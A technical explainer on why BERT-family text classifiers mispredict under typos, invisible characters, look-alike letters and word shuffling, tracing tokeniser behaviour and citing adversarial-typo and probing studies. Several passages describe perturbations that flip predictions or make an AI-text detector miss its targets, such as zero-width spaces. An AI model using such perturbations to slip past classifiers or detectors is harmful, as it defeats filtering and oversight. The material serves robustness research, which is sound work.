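# Why fine-tuned BERT-family text classifiers are brittle to character noise and word-order changes

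## How these classifiers work, and the two ways they fail

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam. Since 2018, developers have commonly built classifiers by adding a small output layer to BERT, a neural network that Google trained on books and encyclopaedia articles, and training the combined network further on labelled examples. The result is called an encoder classifier because BERT is an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers), whereas the networks behind chatbots produce text piece by piece.

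Encoder classifiers score above 90% on standard sentiment tests. Yet one wrong letter can change the class they assign, and the class often stays the same when all the words of a sentence are shuffled. The two most common explanations are the way the program splits text into pieces before the network receives it and the difference between tidy training text and what people type.

### From characters to a class

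A collection of film reviews contains the sentence "the film 's performances are thrilling ." (the odd spacing is in the data). A tokeniser, a program that does not change during training, first turns its characters into tokens, which are entries from a vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 entries. Common words such as "film" have their own entries. The tokeniser splits other words into subword tokens, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where ## marks a piece that continues a word. It also puts a special classification marker in front of the sentence.

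The network then looks up a vector for each token in a table. In the base-sized model, each vector has 768 numbers. The network adds a second vector for the token's position in the sentence and a third that distinguishes the first text from the second when the input is a pair. The letters play no further part, so two spellings that produce different tokens start out as different vectors, however similar they look.

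Twelve layers follow, and each one updates every token's vector with information from the others. The mechanism is attention. If H is the matrix whose rows are the token vectors, a layer multiplies it by three learned weight matrices to get Q, K and V, and computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of the vectors. Row i of QKᵀ holds a score for token i against every token in the sentence. The softmax function turns those scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output for token i is the average of the rows of V under those weights. In this way the vector for "performances" can take in something of "thrilling". Each layer runs twelve such computations side by side and passes the result through a small feed-forward network. Nothing in the formula depends on where a token stands, so in BERT the order of the words reaches the network only through the position vectors.

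For classification only the final vector of the marker at the front matters. Call it C. The output layer multiplies it by a matrix W with one row per class, which gives one score per class, and softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. With two classes, W holds 1,536 numbers, compared with 110 million in the rest of the network. The confidence rounds to 1.00 whenever one class's score exceeds the other's by about 5.3 or more, whether or not the sentence makes sense.

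### Pretraining and fine-tuning

BERT's weights come mainly from masked-word pretraining, in which the model fills in blanks in unlabelled text. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the token positions at random. They replaced the token with a mask at 80% of these positions and with a random vocabulary token at 10%, and left it unchanged at the remaining 10%. Training adjusts the weights to increase the sum of log p(xᵢ | x̃) over the picked positions, where xᵢ is the original token and x̃ is the corrupted text. They also trained the model to predict whether one passage followed another in the source. Training made about forty passes over roughly 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. The deliberate corruption affects only whole tokens and keeps the words in order, so any misspellings in the training text are accidental.

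Fine-tuning starts from those weights and adjusts all of them, along with a new output layer, using labelled examples of one task, such as reviews marked positive or negative. Devlin and colleagues found that two to four passes over the examples worked well, and each of their results took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. The training objective rewards only a high probability for the correct label. It therefore doesn't train the network to use word order if a few telling words are enough to get the labels right, or to tolerate typos if the examples contain few of them.

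### The models

DistilBERT is one of four successors of BERT that matter here. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) built a network from every second layer of BERT and trained it to imitate the probabilities that BERT gives for hidden words. DistilBERT is 40% smaller than BERT and keeps 97% of its score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Because it derives so directly from BERT, it probably shares many of BERT's weaknesses.

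Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's architecture but trained it on ten times as much text, with more computation and without the exercise on consecutive passages. They also replaced the vocabulary with one of 50,000 entries built up from bytes, the units in which computers store characters. This vocabulary can encode any string, so the tokeniser never needs an "unknown" token and can work on raw text without cleaning it up. The encoding did slightly worse on some tasks in early runs, but Liu and colleagues chose it for its generality.

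*DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) changed how the network handles position by giving each token one vector for its content and separate ones for its distance from other tokens. The attention score for a pair of tokens is the sum of three terms: content with content, content with position, and position with content. The reasoning is that words like "deep" and "learning" depend on each other more when they are side by side than when they are in different sentences.

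The third version, described in *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021), kept this attention mechanism and replaced the pretraining task. A smaller helper network fills in masked words with plausible guesses, and the main network labels every token as original or replaced. Only the main network is then fine-tuned. This task trains it to detect out-of-place tokens, but the replacements are again whole vocabulary entries, not misspelled words.

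| Model | Pretraining task | Pretraining text | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | masked words; consecutive passages | 16 GB | 30,000 |
| DistilBERT | imitation of BERT; masked words | same as BERT | same as BERT |
| RoBERTa | masked words | 160 GB | 50,000, from bytes |
| DeBERTa, first version | masked words | 78 GB | same type as RoBERTa |
| DeBERTaV3 | detection of replaced tokens | 160 GB | 128,000 |

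Most pairs of models in the table differ in several ways. If RoBERTa withstands some kind of typo better than BERT, the comparison alone cannot show whether the vocabulary or the extra pretraining text is the reason.

*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, a newer encoder that accepts 8,192 tokens at a time, compared with BERT's 512. Its base version was the first encoder to beat the base version of DeBERTaV3 on GLUE, but *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) found that DeBERTaV3 performed better when both designs were trained on the same data.

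The older family also remains in wide use. Text encoders made up more than 45% of downloads from the 50 most downloaded publishers on Hugging Face, the largest public store of models, while text-generating decoders made up 9.5% (Hugging Face, 2025). The encoder figure includes search models as well as classifiers. One reason for their continued use is that they cost less to run. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) fine-tuned BERT on short film-review sentences and measured an accuracy of 94.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large language model that newer versions have since replaced, reached the same accuracy with a few worked examples in its prompt. A million requests cost an estimated $7.79 with BERT and $599.67 with Claude. On full-length reviews, the language model beat the best encoder by less than two points.

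### The standard test sets

Most experiments on these classifiers use the same few data sets from GLUE. Training sizes are in brackets.

- SST-2: is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? (67,000)
- MNLI: does the first of two sentences entail the second, contradict it, or neither? (392,000)
- RTE: does one text entail another, yes or no? (2,500)
- CoLA: is an English sentence grammatically acceptable? (8,500)
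- QQP: do two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing? (363,000)

Random guessing scores about 50% on a balanced two-class dataset and about 33% on MNLI. A classifier that scores near those levels has lost all useful information about the label.

### Two opposite failures

Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, searched for typing mistakes that change BERT's predictions. In the sentence "a subject like this should inspire reaction in its audience; the pianist does not", their method changed "inspire" to "inspird". The typo barely slows a reader, and the review is still just as unfavourable. But the tokeniser splits "inspird" into "ins", "##pi" and "##rd", none of which relates to inspiring, and the predicted class flips. The paper does not print the two predictions for this sentence, but the flip follows from its definition of an adversarial typo as one that changes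 the prediction. This is over-sensitivity, in which the class changes although the meaning has not.

The review with the thrilling performances shows the opposite failure, under-sensitivity, in which the predicted class stays the same although the meaning has changed or is gone. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) gave the review to a classifier built on RoBERTa, which labelled it positive with a confidence of 1.00. They then shuffled the words. The classifier gave the same label and confidence to "'s thrilling are the performances film." and to two other scrambles.

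A classifier assigns a text x the class f(x), and x′ is an altered version of x. Over-sensitivity means that f(x′) ≠ f(x) although x and x′ have the same correct class. Under-sensitivity means that f(x′) = f(x) although x′ has a different correct class, or has none because it is nonsense. "Brittle" refers to either failure. The two need to be measured separately, because a classifier that gave every text the same class would show no over-sensitivity but would still be useless.

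Labeling the scrambled review "positive" may not be an error. SST-2 has no class for nonsense, and a person who had to choose would probably also pick "positive" because of the word "thrilling". The error is clearer when the new order gives the sentence a different meaning. "The dog bit the man" does not entail "the man bit the dog", but a classifier that matches words between the two sentences will predict that it does.

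Reordering mostly produces under-sensitivity. Pham and colleagues took examples that classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT had labelled correctly, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. On five of six two-class tasks, 75% to 90% of the predictions still matched the original labels. On the sixth, CoLA, accuracy fell to about chance because the classifiers called most of the shuffled sentences unacceptable, which is the right answer for a scrambled sentence. So the classifiers can use word order when the labels depend on it, and any explanation of their failure on the other tasks has to be consistent with that.

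### Clean, average-case and worst-case accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that a classifier labels correctly. Measuring robustness requires a rule for which alterations are allowed, such as "one typing mistake per sentence", and a way of choosing among them. Average-case robustness is accuracy when the alterations are chosen at random. Worst-case robustness is accuracy when a search picks the most damaging allowed alteration for each text, so the classifier gets credit for a text only if it labels every allowed version correctly. Under the same rule, worst-case robustness can't be higher than average-case robustness.

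An experiment by Sun and colleagues gives an idea of the gap between the two, though they do not use these terms. BERT's accuracy on the SST development set was 92.9% on clean text, 86.1% with one typo in a randomly chosen word, and about 70% with one typo in the word that most influenced the training loss, which they found from the network's gradients. The 86.1% probably understates accuracy under truly random typing, because their published procedure tries several misspellings of the chosen word and stops at the first that changes the class. The search for the most damaging typo covers only one word per sentence, so trying every word could push accuracy below 70%.

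Average-case performance better predicts how a classifier will handle careless typing, while worst-case performance better predicts how it will handle a spammer who can try many spellings. Both measures assume that the correct class stays the same, so they measure over-sensitivity. Pham and colleagues argue that a system that understood language should, by contrast, fall to chance on shuffled text, so a high score against the original labels is a sign of failure there.

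## Inspecting the tokenisers: what a typo, an invisible character and an accent turn into

An encoder classifier receives a text only as a sequence of tokens. If T is the tokeniser and g is everything after it, the predicted class for a text x is f(x) = g(T(x)). Two strings with the same tokens therefore get the same class and confidence. If the tokens differ, the class can change, depending on g.

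A tokeniser normally gives the same output for the same string, so reading or running its code shows which spelling changes reach the network. The result applies only to the code version, vocabulary file and settings examined. BERT and DistilBERT use WordPiece, RoBERTa and the first DeBERTa use byte-level byte-pair encoding, and DeBERTaV3 uses SentencePiece.

### WordPiece: BERT and DistilBERT

Google Research's *Tokenization classes* (2024) is a copy of the original BERT tokeniser, and Hugging Face's *Tokenization classes for Bert* (2018) is the version in the most popular library for running these models. Both programs go through the same steps:

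1. Clean-up. The program deletes the null character, the replacement character � (which appears when software misreads a file's encoding) and every character in the Unicode categories for control and formatting characters, Cc and Cf. It turns tabs, line breaks and unusual spaces into ordinary spaces.
2. Chinese characters. The program puts a space on either side of each one.
3. Spaces. It cuts the text into words at the spaces and discards the spaces, however many there are in a row.
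4. Lower-casing and accent removal, in uncased models only. It lower-cases each word, separates accented letters into a plain letter and a combining mark, and drops the marks.
5. Punctuation. It makes each punctuation mark a word of its own. Symbols such as $ and ^ count as punctuation.
6. Matching. It looks up each word in the vocabulary, in pieces if necessary.

The tokeniser's clean-up step handles most invisible characters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of AI-written text with its own clean-up stage, and lists characters in Unicode category Cf, including the zero-width space, the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, the marks that set the direction of writing, and the soft hyphen, which marks where a word may break at the end of a line. BERT's tokeniser, cased or uncased, deletes all of these before it does anything else. If · stands for a zero-width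 space, "thril·ling" and "thrilling" produce the same tokens, so no classifier built on BERT can tell them apart.

When the program deletes a zero-width space that is the only thing between two words, it fuses them, so "good·film" becomes "goodfilm".

Some invisible characters, such as the variation selectors that choose between two ways of drawing the preceding character, are not in Unicode category Cf but in Mn, which also contains combining accents. An uncased model's tokeniser therefore removes them when it strips accents, while a cased model's tokeniser keeps them.

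Cased and uncased models differ most in how they treat accents. Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, which documents a faster version of the same clean-up, gives the example of "Héllo WORLD", which becomes "hello world" with lower-casing switched on. The program separates é into an e and a combining accent before it drops the accent, so it makes no difference whether the input stores é as one character or two. Letters such as ø and ł stay as they are, because Unicode does not treat them as a plain letter plus a mark.

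A cased model skips step 4 entirely, so it treats é and e as different letters, and "THRILLING" and "thrilling" as different words. Stray capitals are therefore character noise only for cased models. Hugging Face's code has a separate switch for accent removal, which follows the lower-casing setting unless the user overrides it.

DistilBERT uses BERT's vocabulary, so all this also applies to its cased and uncased versions if they run with BERT's tokeniser and the matching case setting.

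The lower-casing setting is easy to get wrong. BERT's configuration file doesn't record whether a model is cased, so Google's program infers this from the model's name and stops with an error if the user's setting conflicts with the result. For the Chinese version of BERT, Google's check expects lower-casing, while Hugging Face's default leaves it off.

### How WordPiece matches a word

The matching step is greedy. The program tries the whole word first, then drops letters from the end until what remains is in the vocabulary. It repeats this with the rest of the word, putting ## in front of each candidate, until it reaches the end of the word. Both copies of the code use "unaffable" as their example. The program looks up "unaffable", "unaffabl" and so on down to "un", then "##affable" down to "##aff", and finally "##able". It never goes back to change an earlier piece, even if a shorter one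 would allow a better split of the rest.

The misspelling "inspird", from the experiments of Sun and colleagues, takes nine lookups in uncased BERT:

- "inspird", "inspir", "inspi", "insp", "ins": the vocabulary contains "ins".
- "##pird", "##pir", "##pi": it contains "##pi".
- "##rd": it contains "##rd".

The trace also helps us work out how the tokeniser treats the correct spelling. The search went down to "ins", so the vocabulary doesn't contain "inspir", "inspi" or "insp". "Inspire" must therefore either be a single entry or also start with the piece "ins". Sun and colleagues call the two splits completely different, so it must be a single entry. The one-letter typo has replaced that token with three different ones.

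Greedy matching makes the position of a typo important. Adding a letter to the end of a word leaves all its original prefixes available, so the first piece is at least as long as before. In an example from Sun and colleagues, "robustness" splits into "robust" and "##ness", and the misspelling "robustnesss" keeps both pieces and gains "##s". They suggest that this is why inserted letters did the least damage of the kinds of typo they tried. The first piece isn't protected in this way when a wrong letter comes near the beginning, because the tokeniser can use a long piece only if it matches the misspelled string exactly.

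Some typos also affect the steps before matching. A semicolon typed in place of the first l turns "thrilling" into "thri;ling", which the punctuation step splits into "thri", ";" and "ling". Because "ling" now starts a word, the tokeniser looks for "ling" instead of "##ling", and the two are separate vocabulary entries with separate vectors. A mistyped digit, as in "0wn" for "own", doesn't split the word, so the matching step has to find pieces for the whole string.

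### Byte-level byte-pair encoding: RoBERTa and the first DeBERTa

RoBERTa's tokeniser starts from bytes, and its vocabulary contains all 256 possible bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte. The letter é, the Cyrillic а and the combining acute accent each take two, and a zero-width space takes three.

The other entries come from byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a large body of text and joins it into a new entry. To split a new word, the tokeniser breaks it into bytes and applies these joins in the order they were learned until none fits.

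Suppose the tokeniser's list of joins begins with i+n, in+g and l+l. The string "lling" starts as l, l, i, n, g. The first join gives l, l, in, g, the second gives l, l, ing, and the third gives ll, ing. With the typo "lljng", neither of the first two joins applies, so the result is four tokens (ll, j, n, g) instead of two.

This tokeniser first divides the text into runs of letters, digits or other symbols, then joins characters only within each run. RoBERTa inherited this procedure from GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator. A zero-width space is neither a letter nor a digit, so "thril·ling" becomes the pieces of "thril", one to three tokens for the invisible character, and the pieces of "ling". The invisible character stays in the input because Liu and colleagues applied the encoding to raw text without cleaning it first.

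Without clean-up, two strings that look identical can also have different tokens. For example, "café" looks the same whether its é is a single character or an e followed by a combining accent. The combining accent is not a letter either, so it ends the run of letters, whereas the single character é continues it.

This tokeniser treats a space as the start of the word that follows it, so its vocabulary has separate entries for "film" with and without a leading space. If there are two spaces between words, the extra one becomes its own token.

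### SentencePiece: DeBERTaV3

DeBERTa switched to SentencePiece, a tokenising program from Google, in its second version and kept it in the third. PaddleNLP, another library for these models, so implements their tokeniser as a wrapper around SentencePiece.

SentencePiece cleans up text according to a rule that each model's developers choose. Its *Use custom normalization rule* lists five ready-made rules, including one that changes nothing and two that lower-case the text as well as making other changes. SentencePiece stores the chosen rule in the model file, so it applies automatically wherever the model runs. The default, nmt_nfkc, combines NFKC, a Unicode standard, with some extra treatment of spaces.

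NFKC joins a letter and a separate accent into one character, and replaces typographic variants with their ordinary forms. In an example from Hugging Face's documentation, it turns the single-character ligature in "ﬁne café" into the letters f and i, and keeps the accent on "café". Uncased BERT, by contrast, removes accents but leaves ligatures unchanged. SentencePiece does not fully implement NFKC, so it leaves some character sequences unnormalised.

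The extra treatment of spaces affects the zero-width space. Hugging Face wrote its own version of that part, and the code in docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.23.1* replaces the characters numbered 200B to 200F, which include the zero-width space and both joiners, with an ordinary space. The invisible character in "thril·ling" therefore becomes a space, giving "thril ling". Because SentencePiece records spaces inside its tokens, the tokeniser will now treat "ling" as the start of a new word.

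This result assumes that DeBERTaV3's model file contains the default rule, which is likely, though the documentation does not confirm it. An experiment by Mady and colleagues at least shows that the tokeniser, unlike BERT's, does not delete zero-width spaces. Their DeBERTaV3 detector, trained on cleaned text, missed nearly all AI-written texts containing these characters, but recovered completely when a separate program removed them first. If the tokeniser had deleted them, the altered and unaltered texts would have had the same tokens and scores. Even if the model file contained a rule that left the character alone, "thrilling" would still not reach the network as the familiar word.

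After the clean-up, SentencePiece splits the text with one of several methods. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, studied ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that uses a probabilistic one. In the standard form of that method every vocabulary entry v has a probability p(v), and the tokeniser picks the split v₁, …, vₙ with the largest value of

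log p(v₁) + … + log p(vₙ)

It compares splits of the whole string, so changing a letter at the end of a word can change the first piece. Under greedy matching, this happens only if the vocabulary contains a longer entry that reaches the altered letter.

### The changes side by side

The table gives the result for each tokeniser. "No change" means the tokens are the same as those of the clean text, so the prediction must be the same too. The last column assumes SentencePiece's default rule.

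| Change | BERT, DistilBERT, uncased | BERT, DistilBERT, cased | RoBERTa, first DeBERTa | DeBERTaV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo ("inspird") | other pieces: ins, ##pi, ##rd | other pieces | other pieces | other pieces |
| Zero-width space inside a word | no change | no change | word breaks in two, with 1–3 extra tokens between | word breaks in two |
| Look-alike letter (Cyrillic а for a) | other pieces, or unknown token | other pieces, or unknown token | other pieces | other pieces, or unknown token for that letter |
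| Accented letter (é for e) | no change | usually other pieces | usually other pieces | usually other pieces |
| Combining accent after e | no change | extra piece, or unknown token | word breaks at the accent | same as é |
| Second space between words | no change | no change | one extra token | no change |
| Space inside a word | two words | two words | two words | two words |
| Capitals (THRILLING) | no change | usually other pieces | usually other pieces | usually other pieces |

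None of the tokenisers protects against ordinary typos. Their clean-up rules deal with how characters are encoded, and "inspird" is a valid string of lower-case letters. Correcting it to "inspire" would require information about which words exist.

The models differ mainly in the rows on invisible characters, accents, spaces and capitals. For these changes, the clean-up can explain a difference in robustness without reference to the network or its pretraining. A classifier built on BERT should therefore lose no accuracy to zero-width spaces inside words, and an uncased one should lose none to accents on ordinary letters. If a test finds a loss, the testers must have used other characters or bypassed the standard clean-up.

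None of the clean-up rules in the table changes look-alike letters. Unicode treats the Cyrillic а and the Latin a as unrelated characters, so neither accent removal nor NFKC converts one to the other. Mady and colleagues had to write a separate list of replacements for their detector. Full-width Latin letters, which are used in East Asian typography, are an exception. Unicode classes them as variants of the ordinary letters, so NFKC converts them.

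### When a strange character becomes an unknown token

The tokeniser sometimes replaces a strange character with an unknown token. All unknown tokens share a single vector, so this wipes out the word. This is one common explanation of these failures, but the replacement happens less often than people assume.

WordPiece produces an unknown token in two situations, one of which is when a word exceeds a maximum length, set at 100 characters in Hugging Face's code and 200 in Google's. English words are much shorter than this, but holding down a key could produce a string that exceeds the limit.

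The other arises during matching. If the program reaches a position where the vocabulary has no piece for even the next single character, it discards the pieces it has already found and outputs one unknown token for the entire word. For example, the program doesn't count emoji as punctuation, so it treats "great" and an emoji typed directly after it as one word. If the vocabulary has no continuation piece for that emoji, one unknown token replaces both. With a space in between, only the emoji is lost. A rare Chinese character does less harm because the clean-up has already put spaces around it.

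So the result depends on whether the vocabulary contains the single character. Typical look-alike letters are in the vocabulary. Mady and colleagues ran words containing such letters through the tokenisers of cased BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 and found no unknown tokens. Each tokeniser instead broke the words into pieces, producing several times as many tokens as for the clean text. According to a comment in Google's code, BERT's English vocabulary contains Chinese characters because the English Wikipedia contains some Chinese words. The Cyrillic and Greek letters probably got in the same way.

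That result covers only the look-alike letters in one benchmark. A character from a rarer script, or a combining mark in cased BERT, may still be missing from the vocabulary, and the only way to know is to check. RoBERTa's tokeniser can always fall back on bytes, so it never needs an unknown token. SentencePiece may need one, but it normally marks only the unfamiliar character as unknown and keeps the pieces on either side.

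Developers can also create unknown tokens by accident. Apache OpenNLP's Java documentation, *Package opennlp.tools.tokenize*, warns against sending raw text straight to the matching step. An uncased vocabulary contains no capital letters, so matching fails at the first letter of every capitalised word. The resulting errors come from a faulty set-up and aren't evidence of sensitivity to typos.

### Fragmentation

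A typo usually fragments a familiar word into several unrelated subword tokens. The network then looks up the vectors for "ins", "##pi" and "##rd" instead of the vector for "inspire". Pretraining gave each of those pieces a vector that reflects the words it normally appears in, so the network receives misleading information about the word, whereas an unknown token would have given it almost no information.

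A typo also affects the tokens after it. "Inspird" takes up two more positions than "inspire", so every later token moves two places to the right and, in BERT, receives a different position vector. In a text close to the 512-token limit, the extra tokens push the last words out of the input.

Li and colleagues worked out a way to classify the damage. Let S be the collection of tokens for the correct word and S̃ the collection for the misspelled one, counting repeated tokens separately. They define

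- O = S ∩ S̃, the tokens that both spellings share,
- M = S − O, the tokens that the typo removes,
- A = S̃ − O, the tokens that it adds.

If O is empty, none of the original tokens remain. In one of the paper's examples, "tasty" is a single token, but the misspelling "taaasty" is split into "ta", "aa" and "sty". "Inspird" belongs in the same group. If M is empty, all the original tokens remain and the typo only adds more, as in "robustnesss". Other words keep some of their original tokens and lose the rest.

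Their example of "stun" shows that the splitting method matters. They list "stun" as "s" and "tun", but "stunn" as "stu" and "nn", so adding a letter at the end changes the first piece. WordPiece could not have produced both splits, because if its vocabulary contained "stu", greedy matching would have chosen that piece for the correct spelling too.

To find out how common each kind of damage is, Li and colleagues added typos to adjectives from a list of positive and negative words, either by hitting a neighbouring key or by swapping two letters. They left the first and last letters alone, and used only words of more than four letters for the neighbouring-key typos, so that people could still recognise the result. With BERT's tokeniser, 50% of the typos left none of the original tokens (36% were in words that had been a single token, and 14% in words that had been several). Another 49% kept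 at least one token (the figures are rounded). The numbers for ALBERT were almost the same.

RoBERTa's tokeniser did somewhat worse. 58% of the typos left none of the word's original tokens, and in 46% the lost word had been a single token. Its larger vocabulary may be responsible, because the more whole words a vocabulary contains, the more words can lose their only token to a typo. If so, DeBERTaV3, with 128,000 entries, should be even more vulnerable, although Li and colleagues did not test it. The adjectives are a fair sample of the words that decide a film review's class, but the sample lacks short function words such as "the" and "not".

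They also collected words with repeated letters from 1.6 million tweets. For 70% of these, the normal spelling was a single token in BERT's tokeniser, and the repeated letters made that token disappear. Another 22% kept all their original tokens and gained extra ones at the end. Greedy matching normally preserves a known word when only its last letter is repeated, so most of the 70% probably had letters repeated in the middle, like "crazzzzzy".

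Anyone can reproduce these splits by running the code, but that doesn't show whether fragmentation causes the wrong predictions. A network with twelve layers of attention might learn to combine "ins", "##pi" and "##rd" into something close to "inspire", as it combines "robust" and "##ness".

### Why reordered words keep their tokens

Moving whole words around causes almost no fragmentation, because BERT's tokeniser first splits the text into words and then tokenises each one independently. If t(w) is the list of tokens for the word w, a sentence w₁ w₂ … wₙ becomes t(w₁), t(w₂), …, t(wₙ) joined end to end, and shuffling the words only changes the order of these lists. In the notation of Li and colleagues, applied to a whole sentence, M and A are both empty.

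In their experiments, Pham and colleagues scrambled the film review "the film 's performances are thrilling ." One of the scrambles is "'s thrilling are the performances film." The full stop now touches "film", but the tokeniser's punctuation step separates them, so uncased BERT gets the same tokens from both sentences, each the same number of times.

Pham and colleagues used RoBERTa for this example, and its tokens change slightly in the scramble because they include the preceding space. "The" has no space before it in the original but has one in the scramble, so it gets a different vocabulary entry. The apostrophe and the full stop change in the same way. "Film", "performances", "are" and "thrilling" keep their tokens because they have a space before them in both versions. In a long text, shuffling can also change which words fall beyond the 512-token limit.

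Shuffling the letters inside a word is a different operation, and for the tokeniser it amounts to a severe typo.

When the words of a review are shuffled, the tokeniser passes on the tokens in their new order, so word order is not lost at this stage either. Fragmentation therefore cannot explain why a classifier gives the shuffled review the same label as the original. The cause must lie in how the network uses the positions it receives.

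## Probing the encoder: how much of a word's meaning survives when it is split

Fragmentation would do no harm if the encoder could recover the intended word, "inspire", from the pieces "ins", "##pi" and "##rd". Researchers study this with probes, tests that read information from a network's internal vectors.

### The CoLeS probe

Li and colleagues built a probe called CoLeS, short for Contrastive Lexical Semantic. They gave a pretrained network a sentiment adjective and then a misspelling of it, each on its own without a sentence around it. They averaged the network's output vectors into a single vector for each spelling, u for the correct one and v for the misspelled one, and computed the cosine similarity

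cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

In these networks even unrelated words have fairly similar vectors, so a similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Li and colleagues used the similarity between the correctly spelled adjectives and the word "the". If a misspelling scores below this baseline, its vector is less similar to the original word's vector than the vector for "the" is.

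They scored each kind of token damage separately, leaving out misspellings that only remove tokens, because these almost never occur.

| Effect on the word's tokens | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a single whole-word token | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Replaces all of several tokens | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Keeps some tokens and replaces others | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Keeps all tokens and adds more | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
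| Baseline: the word "the" | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

In all three models, similarity rises with the share of original tokens that survive, but BERT's scores are poor throughout. Even when every original token survived, the misspelling was no closer to the correct word than "the" was. That category consists entirely of stretched words from tweets, such as "hilariousss", because none of the artificial typos left all the tokens in place. On typos alone, BERT scored between 0.34 and 0.58, with the lowest score for the 36% of typos that destroyed a whole-word token.

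The scores can't be compared across models, because unrelated words are typically more similar in some models than in others. RoBERTa's score of 0.54 against BERT's 0.29 is therefore not evidence that RoBERTa preserves more meaning.

Word splitting can also skew similarity comparisons within one model. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, examined pairs of correctly spelled words and found that BERT gives higher similarities when both words are split than when only one is, even if the words are equally related. The top row of the table compares a whole word with a split one, while the next two rows compare split words with each other, so this effect may explain some of the gap between 0.29 and 0.41.

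A second test by Li and colleagues avoids the problem by looking at predictions. They gave models fine-tuned on the film-review sentences of SST-2 misspellings of adjectives that the models had labelled correctly, so accuracy without typos was 100%. With typos, BERT's accuracy was 59% when the adjective had been a single token and that token was lost, 66% when it had been several tokens and all were lost, and 79% when some survived. RoBERTa's figures were 60%, 57% and 74%. Weighted by how often each kind of damage occurs, overall accuracy was about 70% for BERT and 66% for RoBERTa.

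One typo in an isolated sentiment word changes the label roughly three times in ten. That is a large loss, but some of the sentiment remains even when the similarity score is far below the baseline, so the scores understate what a classifier can still use. The experiments did not include DistilBERT or any version of DeBERTa.

### Extra pieces inside and after a word

Keeping all the original tokens doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. Li and colleagues found that BERT labelled 91% of stretched words correctly when the extra tokens came at the end, but only 74% when they came between the original ones, as in "insuubstantial". The cosine similarities were 0.70 and 0.59 respectively. RoBERTa and ALBERT showed the same pattern. However, with BERT's tokeniser, words with extra tokens in the middle round to 0% of the stretched words, so the 74% must come from very few examples.

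The number of extra tokens also matters. For 23 words, Li and colleagues found at least three stretched versions that differed only in how often they repeated the same extra token, such as "amazing" followed by two or three copies of "gg". For 17 of these words, similarity fell as the number of copies rose. This is partly because each extra "gg" adds another vector to the average and dilutes the rest. But the versions with the lowest similarity, which all had at least two extra tokens, were also all misclassified.

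When only some of a misspelled word's tokens survive, long ones preserve more of its meaning than short ones. "Phenomenall" keeps the piece "phenomena" and stays close to the correct spelling, whereas "redeeem" keeps only "red", which is unrelated to redeeming.

### Stored and computed meanings

Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021), in *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, offer an explanation for why the loss of a whole-word token is so harmful. They borrow from psychology the idea that a reader can either look up the meaning of a complex word in memory or compute it from the word's parts, and they argue that BERT does both:

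- "Stabilize" has its own vocabulary entry, so its meaning is stored in one vector.
- "Mobilize" is split into "mob", "##ili" and "##ze", which are useless as clues. But the word occurs 6,904 times in the English Wikipedia, so pretraining can store the meaning of this particular sequence in the network's weights.
- "Templatize" is split into "te", "##mp", "##lat" and "##ize" and never occurs there. The network has to compute its meaning from the pieces.

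Hofmann and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether single words came from favourable or unfavourable Amazon reviews. One version received the usual tokens, while the other received each word split into its stem and its prefixes or suffixes, all taken from the same vocabulary. Splitting words this way raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.624 to 0.639. In a similar test that involved identifying the topic of words from Reddit, the score rose from 0.664 to 0.701. The gain came from rare and moderately rare words. For words that occurred more than 500 times, the usual tokens did as well or better, as one would expect if the network had stored those words' meanings.

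The average gains are small, but a bad split can make predictions much worse for individual words. The usual tokeniser splits "overseasoned" into "overseas" and "##oned", and with those pieces BERT gave the correct class, negative, an average probability of 0.22. When the word was split into "over" and "seasoned", the probability was 0.96.

A misspelling such as "inspird" bypasses the stored vector for "inspire" and is too rare for pretraining to have stored its sequence of tokens. The encoder also cannot compute the word's meaning from the pieces, because they have no useful meaning themselves. A very common misspelling should do less harm, because it may have appeared often enough in pretraining for the network to store it.

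This also explains why typos remove the most meaning from common words. BERT's tokeniser already splits a rare word into pieces, and one of them often survives a typo. Li and colleagues found that 78% of typos in split adjectives left at least one original token, while typos in whole-word adjectives left none. Because the adjectives that determine a review's class tend to be common, a single typo can remove much of the evidence for the label.

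### Can the network put the pieces back together?

BERT handles splits of correctly spelled words reasonably well. Garí Soler and colleagues compared how BERT and WordNet, a database of word meanings, rank pairs of words by similarity. For nouns with a single meaning, the rank correlation was 0.49 when both words were whole, 0.41 when one was split and 0.43 when both were. For nouns with several meanings, splitting didn't lower the correlation. Splitting words into more pieces didn't reliably make results worse either, so the number of pieces can't fully explain why BERT performs poorly on misspelled words.

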